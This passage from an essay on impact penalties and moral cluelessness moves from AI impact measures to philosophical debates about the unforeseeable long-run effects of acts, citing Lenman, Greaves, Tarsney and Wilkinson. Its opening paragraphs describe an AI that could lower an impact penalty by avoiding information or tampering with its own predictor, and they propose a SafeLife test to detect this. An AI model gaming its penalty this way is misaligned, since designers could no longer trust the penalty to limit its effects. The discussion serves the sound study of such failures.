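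The attainable utility agent comes closer, since its penalty depends on its own learned estimate of what it could achieve. But that estimate concerns one compressed number, and the network that produces it stays fixed while the agent learns its task, so the agent cannot lower its penalty by learning less. Turner and colleagues also say that nobody had yet tried the method in partly hidden worlds, where an agent's predictions differ from the real effects of its actions.

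In climate attribution, the scientists who make the predictions are separate from what they study. Emissions come from billions of people who gain nothing if a model underestimates the risk of a heatwave. An AI that loses reward for its predicted impact might gain from a bad prediction, which it could get by avoiding information or tampering with its predictor. Decades of experience with climate models can't show how often this would happen.

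SafeLife could help test whether an impact penalty based on an agent's beliefs leads the agent to stay ignorant. A designer could hide some of the board behind a door that the agent can open without any loss, and calculate the penalty from what the agent believes when it acts. If this agent completes its task without opening the door, while an agent without the penalty looks inside first, the penalty is why the first agent stayed ignorant.

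## What this means for judging effects on the distant future

Someone deciding what to do usually wants to know whether an action makes the world better, not just how much it changes the world. Naiff and Goel note that chaotic effects, such as a lifted finger changing who is born, trouble moral philosophers as well as AI designers. Greaves (2016) assumes determinism in *Cluelessness*. One of any two precisely described acts then has better consequences than the other, unless they tie, but it may be impossible to know which.

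### Lenman's argument

James Lenman argued in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that we almost never know. His target was consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. In his best-known example, a bandit in southern Germany in 100 BC spares a pregnant woman, who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) sets out his reasoning in steps, which come to this:

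1. Many acts, including trivial ones, change who is born.
2. Each such change has further effects, which keep spreading for as long as there are people.
3. These effects are far larger than the ones we can foresee, and we can't tell whether they are good or bad overall.
4. According to consequentialism, an act is right only if no alternative would actually have had better total consequences.
5. So if consequentialism is true, we can almost never tell whether an act is right.
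6. But we sometimes can. Hitler was plainly wrong to start the Holocaust, although that too changed who was born afterwards.
7. So consequentialism is false.

Greaves supports the first premise with the example of stopping to help an old lady across the road. You both get home a little later, and on the way you slightly delay other people, who delay others. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, and everything that child does differently is also an effect of your stopping.

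G. E. Moore in 1903 and J. J. C. Smart in 1973 suggested that an act's effects shrink with time, and Smart compared them to ripples on a pond. Greaves replies that the number of people whose existence depends on the act probably grows with each generation. Some large events may not depend much on which individuals exist, since something like the Holocaust might have happened without Hitler. Small acts would then affect those events less, but different people would still live different lives, and the differences between those lives easily outweigh the benefit of one safe crossing.

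MIT OpenCourseWare suggests a narrower idea of consequences. In everyday speech, we often treat a chain of causes as broken when someone else makes a free choice or a coincidence intervenes. On this view, Hitler's crimes wouldn't count as consequences of the bandit's mercy. But consequentialists think we have reason to relieve a famine whether a corrupt government or a drought caused it, so it would be odd for them to ignore harm because someone else chose to do it. The narrower idea also doesn't deal with a hurricane that forms without anyone's choice.

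### A large difference with an expected value of zero

Greaves uses the mathematics of random walks to show that the unforeseeable good and bad effects don't cancel out well enough for us to ignore them. Suppose helping the old lady is worth 1 and changes a number of later events. Each change is equally likely to make the world better or worse by 1, independently of the others.

| Later events changed | Average size of their total effect | Chance that helping turns out better | Expected gain from helping |
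|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 100 | 8 | 54% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 80 | 50.4% | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 800 | 50.04% | 1 |

A million changes mostly cancel out, leaving a total with an average size of about 800 instead of a million, but 800 is still far larger than the value of the crossing. This average size is a same-world difference measured in value, and it grows without limit as the number of changes increases. Their expected value is exactly zero, because each change is as likely to be good as bad. Helping therefore has the higher expected value, although its chance of turning out better is barely above 50%.

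Lenman is right, then, that we can't know which act will have the best actual consequences. Greaves replies that consequentialists can choose by expected value. When the unforeseeable effects are symmetrical, expected value depends only on the foreseeable ones. She counts even a very unlikely effect as foreseeable if we have reason to think that one act makes it more likely than another does.

Lenman thought that the foreseeable effects would still give us only a very weak reason. In his example, a commander who has no idea which of two plans for the D-Day landings is better learns that one of them will break a dog's leg. But a reason doesn't become weaker because larger things are also at stake. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that shares Lenman's title, makes the same point about high stakes we can't see. Suppose you must choose between two sealed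 envelopes, each equally likely to hold a million dollars or nothing. If someone offers you a dollar to take the left envelope, you should accept.

Lenman also asked why a consequentialist should choose by expected value. We can't answer that doing so produces the best actual results unless we know those results. MIT OpenCourseWare replies that expected value may be the standard of right action, not just a method for getting good results. This changes the theory but fits better with how we assign blame, since we don't usually blame people for effects they couldn't have foreseen.

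We may also have evidence about results if we judge patterns of action instead of single acts. Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, argues on statistical grounds that some patterns tend to have better consequences. In the example above, a single act that changes a million events has a 50.04% chance of turning out better. If people do a million such acts and the effects are independent, the total has an 84% chance of being better, and with four million acts the chance is 98%. Real effects overlap, so these figures only illustrate the principle.

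Consequentialism might be true even if we were clueless about the distant effects of our actions. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares Lenman's argument to scepticism about the external world. A sceptic may show that we can't know what the external world is like, but this gives us little reason to conclude that it doesn't exist. The comparison defends the truth of consequentialism but doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

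### Are the good and bad effects equally likely?

The expected-value reply works only if the unforeseeable effects are symmetrical. Greaves argues that for every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. We have no more reason to believe one than the other, so we should give them the same probability.

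Lenman objected that this relies on the Principle of Indifference, the principle that we should assign equal probabilities to possibilities when our evidence doesn't favour any of them. This principle can give contradictory probabilities. Suppose you know only that someone will take a book from a shelf and that its cover has a single colour. The probability that the cover is red is one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one tenth if they are ten colours including red.

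Greaves accepts that the principle needs restrictions, but argues against giving it up completely. Statisticians who analyse medical trials often start by spreading probability evenly over the possible results, and we follow medical advice based on their work. She admits that nobody yet knows how to state the right restrictions, but thinks the principle clearly works in the case of the old lady.

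For some effects, chaos gives a better reason for symmetry than ignorance does. Mixing eventually makes the probability of a hurricane nearly the same whether or not you lift your finger, so we don't need to decide how to divide up the possibilities. But this covers only effects that mix, and a kind act might also have effects that don't, such as inspiring onlookers to be kind.

Effects that are almost equally likely to be good or bad may still matter when the stakes are large. If each of the million changes in the example has a 50.0001% chance of being good, their expected total is 2, twice the value of the crossing. Flipping one of the 1,001 switches in the earlier example hardly changes the probability of a hurricane, but if the lives of all eight billion people depended on whether the hurricane happened, the expected number of deaths would still change by about 13. Although the designer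 of an impact penalty can ignore such a small change in probability, someone who wants to save as many lives as possible on average has to take it into account.

The symmetry argument survives if we don't know which way a small bias points. If the chance that the changes are good is equally likely to be 49.9999% or 50.0001%, the expected total is again zero. The argument fails once we have even weak evidence about the direction, because huge stakes multiply the effect of that evidence. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between harmless and serious cluelessness fails, and that the problem is worse than she believes. The onlookers show how this could happen, since almost any act has some tendencies its alternative lacks.

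### When there are reasons on both sides

Greaves calls the old lady's case simple cluelessness. In what she calls complex cluelessness, we have some reasons to think that the less foreseeable effects of one act will tend to be better than those of another, other reasons to think they will tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators mainly count the deaths of young children that the nets prevent. But children who survive may have children of their own, while falling child mortality may lead parents to have fewer. Any resulting population growth may be good or bad. Foreign money might also reduce the pressure on governments to provide health care themselves. These considerations don't come in mirror-image pairs, so the Principle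 of Indifference doesn't apply.

Suppose a donation's direct benefit is worth 100, and its effects through population and politics are worth either +1,000 or −1,000. If p is the probability that they are good, the donation's expected value is

100 + 1,000p − 1,000(1 − p) = 2,000p − 900.

The donation is better than nothing if p is above 0.45. A person with an imprecise credence of 0.4 to 0.6 gets an expected value anywhere from −100 to +300. Greaves compares three rules for such a person:

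| Rule | Donating | Not donating |
|---|---|---|
| An act is permissible unless some alternative is better for every value of p | permissible | permissible |
| An act is permissible only if no alternative is better for any value of p | impermissible | impermissible |
| Only verdicts that hold for every value of p are definite | indeterminate | indeterminate |

She thinks the last rule best explains why these choices make people uneasy. If both acts were simply permissible, choosing between them should be as easy as choosing between two equally good meals. But she isn't sure how serious the problem is. Choosing a job or deciding whether to have children also involves reasons that are hard to weigh, and most people don't find these decisions impossible.

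An unranked pair differs from a tie. If p were exactly 0.45, the two options would be equally good, and a sponsor who added 10 to the direct benefit would make donating better. With p anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the extra 10 only shifts the range to −90 to +310, so the options are still unranked. More research may not rank them, since narrowing p to between 0.42 and 0.55 still gives a range of −60 to +200 without the sponsor's 10.

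Effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, have recently returned to this problem. One of their examples is a pause in AI development, which could give both safety researchers and less careful developers time to catch up. Some conclude that it is indeterminate whether a pause would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, and they apply the same reasoning to many other attempts to improve the distant future.

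Critics answer that every choice is a kind of bet, so we may as well use our best guess. They would average the probabilities we consider reasonable. If we give equal weight to every value from 0.4 to 0.6, p is 0.5, and the donation is worth 100. Defenders of indeterminate beliefs reply that these weights are as arbitrary as a single guess. They add that having to choose doesn't force us to rank the total consequences. Other reasons, such as a duty to end cruelty happening now or a rule against harming people, can decide between the remaining options.

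Defenders are right that an action needn't reveal a belief about its total consequences, but their ranges are also arbitrary. If the lower end of p were 0.46 instead of 0.4, every value in the range would favour donating. Whether the donation is unranked therefore depends on a boundary that nobody can justify precisely.

### Consequences nobody has thought of

Even an imprecise credence requires a list of possibilities, and an agent may not have thought of the one that matters most. Philosophers call this unawareness. In the late 1920s, Thomas Midgley and his colleagues developed chlorofluorocarbons as a safe replacement for the poisonous gases in refrigerators. They couldn't assign a probability to the destruction of the ozone layer, because nobody had thought of it. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described the danger in 1974. Tarsney (2023) notes in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*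 that most of the threats to humanity's survival that worry people today were unimaginable a hundred years ago.

An agent can add a catch-all possibility, "something I haven't thought of", but must still give it a value. Suppose an act's known effects are worth 1, and there is a 10% chance of an important effect that nobody has imagined. If that effect's average value could reasonably be anywhere from −20 to +20, it contributes between −2 and +2. The act's total is then between −1 and +3, so the act is again unranked.

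The unimagined effects of two options plausibly cancel out when the options are similar, like two roads to work. This is less plausible when comparing a new chemical that will spread through the atmosphere with older ones, because people have much more experience with the older ones. Past surprises give some evidence about which kinds of action tend to go wrong, but only for effects that someone later noticed, and mostly over decades rather than millennia.

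### How soon influence washes out

So far, the argument has been about whether distant effects are good or bad. Tarsney asks instead how long people's foreseeable influence on the future can last. He is challenging longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on our possible effects on the far future. He notes that in Philip Tetlock's research, the accuracy of experts' political forecasts fell towards chance over five years but stayed above it. He knows of no comparable evidence about forecasts for more than a century ahead.

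Tarsney compares two ways to spend a million dollars. One is a public health programme that gives people a total of 10,000 extra years of healthy life. The other tries to reduce the risk of human extinction, and its benefits begin a thousand years from now. Let p be the amount by which the money raises the probability that civilisation exists at that time. Later events may erase this difference. A catastrophe could destroy a civilisation that had survived, or another intelligent species could replace one that had died out. Tarsney calls these nullifying events. If they occur at an average rate of r a year, the difference in the probability that civilisation exists t years later is

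p·e^(−rt).

This difference in belief concerns one variable and shrinks exponentially, while the value at stake may grow. Tarsney considers one future in which people stay on Earth and another in which they spread outwards at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million people around the average star.

He tries to choose numbers that are unfavourable to longtermism. He supposes that if humanity devoted all its work for a thousand years to survival, it would raise its chance of surviving by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

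If people stay on Earth, six billion of them enjoy a healthy year of life every year. The expected benefit starts at 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6,000,000,000, or 0.00012 healthy years per year. If nullifying events are common enough that we can ignore the Earth's eventual end, the total expected benefit over time is 0.00012/r healthy years. This exceeds the health programme's 10,000 years only if r is below 0.000000012 per year, or about one event every 83 million years.

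If people spread through space, the number of stars they can reach grows with the cube of time. The benefit then depends on adding up t³e^(−rt), which gives 6/r⁴, so making nullifying events ten times rarer multiplies the total by about 10,000. It grows more slowly once the settlers have filled the Milky Way, after about 1.3 million years. The table gives the expected value of reducing extinction risk as a multiple of the health programme's value:

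| Average time between nullifying events | If people settle other stars | If people stay on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 years | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 10,000 years | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 100,000 years | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 million years | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 100 million years | 450 billion | 1.2 |

If humanity settles other stars, the break-even point is one nullifying event about every 7,400 years. The results also depend heavily on the other numbers. If p is 10⁻¹⁰ and each year of life on Earth becomes a hundred times as valuable, reducing extinction risk is the better choice even without space travel, as long as nullifying events happen less often than about once every 170 years.

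Tarsney doesn't know which row is right, so he averages over them. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that people will settle other stars and, if they do, a one in a thousand chance that nullifying events are at least a million years apart. That gives a one in a million chance of a result 47 million times as good as the health programme, which is worth 47 health programmes on average. The case for longtermism then still holds, but it depends on very small probabilities of enormous benefits. Tarsney says most of the advantage may come from possibilities with a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less, and that it isn't clear we should base our decisions on such possibilities.

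The model also explains why extinction is a special case. An influence lasts only if both the state an action produces and the state it prevents tend to persist. Both a civilisation and its absence can last for a very long time, but social rules are usually easier to reverse. In the earlier example, the side of the road people drive on had a 0.1% chance each year of switching in either direction, so only about 14% of the original difference would be left after a thousand years. An effect can also persist without mattering to anyone, as when you bury an object that doesn't corrode and can be fairly sure it will still be there in a million years.

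Tarsney thinks ignorance is a bigger obstacle than lack of power. Someone of ordinary strength who knew the probable results of every possible action could write a book of instructions for the people who matter most, with enough new theorems and accurate predictions to convince them to follow it. But the model assumes that the million dollars reduces the risk of extinction on balance and that its effects can have precise probabilities. Someone who can't tell whether the money would raise or lower that risk can't use the table.

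### Calculations that take too long

A different objection is that we couldn't do the calculations longtermism requires even if we had all the relevant facts. A belief network describes how the probability of each statement depends on the truth of others. In 1990, Gregory Cooper proved that deciding whether a given statement in such a network has any chance of being true is NP-hard. If P and NP are different, as most computer scientists believe, no method can answer every such question in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

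For example, a complicated logical formula about how 300 coins land has a probability above zero exactly if at least one arrangement of heads and tails makes it true. There are far too many arrangements to try one by one, and for some formulas nobody knows a method that is much faster.

According to the objection, a sufficiently terrible catastrophe is worth preventing if it has any chance of happening, but not if it is impossible. We therefore need to separate possible catastrophes from impossible ones, and no efficient method can do that for every network.

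The theorem applies equally to a doctor reasoning about symptoms, so it can't count against longtermism alone. It concerns the hardest cases, and real networks may be much easier. We also rarely need an exact answer. Simulating a network 10,000 times gives the probability of a statement to within about one percentage point, however complicated the network is. Tarsney defines the relevant probabilities by what an agent with limited reasoning ability can get from its evidence, so an agent that can't finish the calculation still has probabilities.

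But simulation works poorly for the tiny probabilities that matter most in extreme cases. Distinguishing a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ from zero would take around 10¹⁸ runs. The computational objection is therefore weak against plans whose effects are moderately likely, but much stronger against plans that depend on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

### Chaos in an infinite universe

The expected-value reply also assumes the totals are finite. If the universe contains infinitely many people, its total value is typically infinite or undefined whatever anyone does. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, point out that many theories behind longtermism then seem to imply that none of our options is better than any other.

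One solution is to add up only the differences between two futures, starting here and now and working outwards. If helping the old lady is worth 1 and changes nothing else, the running total stays at 1, so helping is better. This works in an infinite universe without chaos. Hayden Wilkinson's *Chaos, add infinitum* considers a universe that is both infinite and chaotic.

In such a universe, the act keeps making later events better or worse. If each difference is +1 or −1 at random, the running total is a random walk, which is certain to keep crossing zero forever, so this method ranks neither future above the other. Greaves's solution to the problem of chaos relies on expected values, but we can't average the differences between pairs of futures if those differences have no totals. Wilkinson argues that a repair is possible, but only if we accept some peculiar consequences for how we add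 up value.

The order of the calculation matters here, as it did for Armstrong's penalty. If we first average the possible differences at each point in time, we get 1 for the crossing and 0 for every later event, so the total is 1. But an infinite series of gains and losses can add up to different totals in different orders. If we start with the crossing and work outwards, we have to explain why our own position should affect which future is better.

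A finite future can cause a similar problem. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson argues that the evidence plausibly supports a probability distribution for which the expected value of humanity's future is undefined. He compares it to the Pasadena game, in which you toss a coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the stake is 2ⁿ/n dollars, which you win if n is odd and lose if n is even. The possible results contribute 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on to the expected value. These terms add up to about 0.69 in that order, but they can add up to any number if the order is changed.

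Without chaos, we could still compare two such futures. If helping the old lady always made the world better by exactly 1, the difference would be 1, even though neither future had an expected value. But chaos makes the later parts of the two futures nearly unrelated. If their values follow a Cauchy distribution, another of Wilkinson's examples, the difference between two unrelated draws has no expected value either, so the unforeseeable effects don't cancel, even if they are symmetrical.

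### A ban on causing harm

Unforeseeable effects may be an even bigger problem for people who reject consequentialism. Many of them believe that harming someone is worse than failing to help someone else to the same degree. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue in *The Paralysis Argument* (2021) that this belief, combined with the long-run effects of ordinary acts, implies that we should do as little as possible.

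Suppose that driving to the shops changes the timing of events and so, over the following centuries, causes 1,000 early deaths and prevents 1,000 others. You can't predict who will be affected. For a consequentialist, the expected effects cancel. But if causing a death counts twice as much as preventing one, the drive scores −2,000 + 1,000, or −1,000, which far outweighs the benefit of getting groceries. Staying at home also affects who lives and dies, but on this view you merely allow those deaths, so the safest course is to keep as still as you can.

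One response is to forbid only acts that raise somebody's risk of harm. The drive changes who dies, but as far as you can tell it leaves everyone's chance of an early death the same. A rule based on the belief difference therefore permits the drive, while a rule based on the same-world difference forbids it. But this response also permits some acts that most people would condemn, such as releasing a chemical that will kill 100 people in a city and save 100 others, all at random.

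Another response is that we aren't responsible for harms that happen through other people's free choices. This would excuse the driver for most of the harm later people do, but not for a hurricane that the drive helped to redirect. It also isn't clear why a free choice should matter if the person making it knows nothing about the harm.

Mogensen and MacAskill prefer to accept a demanding duty to benefit people in the long run. Large enough foreseeable benefits can outweigh the harms an act causes, even when those harms are given extra weight. In the example, the act would have to be expected to save more than 1,000 lives beyond those saved by chance. A trip to the shops can't do that, but successful work against a major threat to humanity might.
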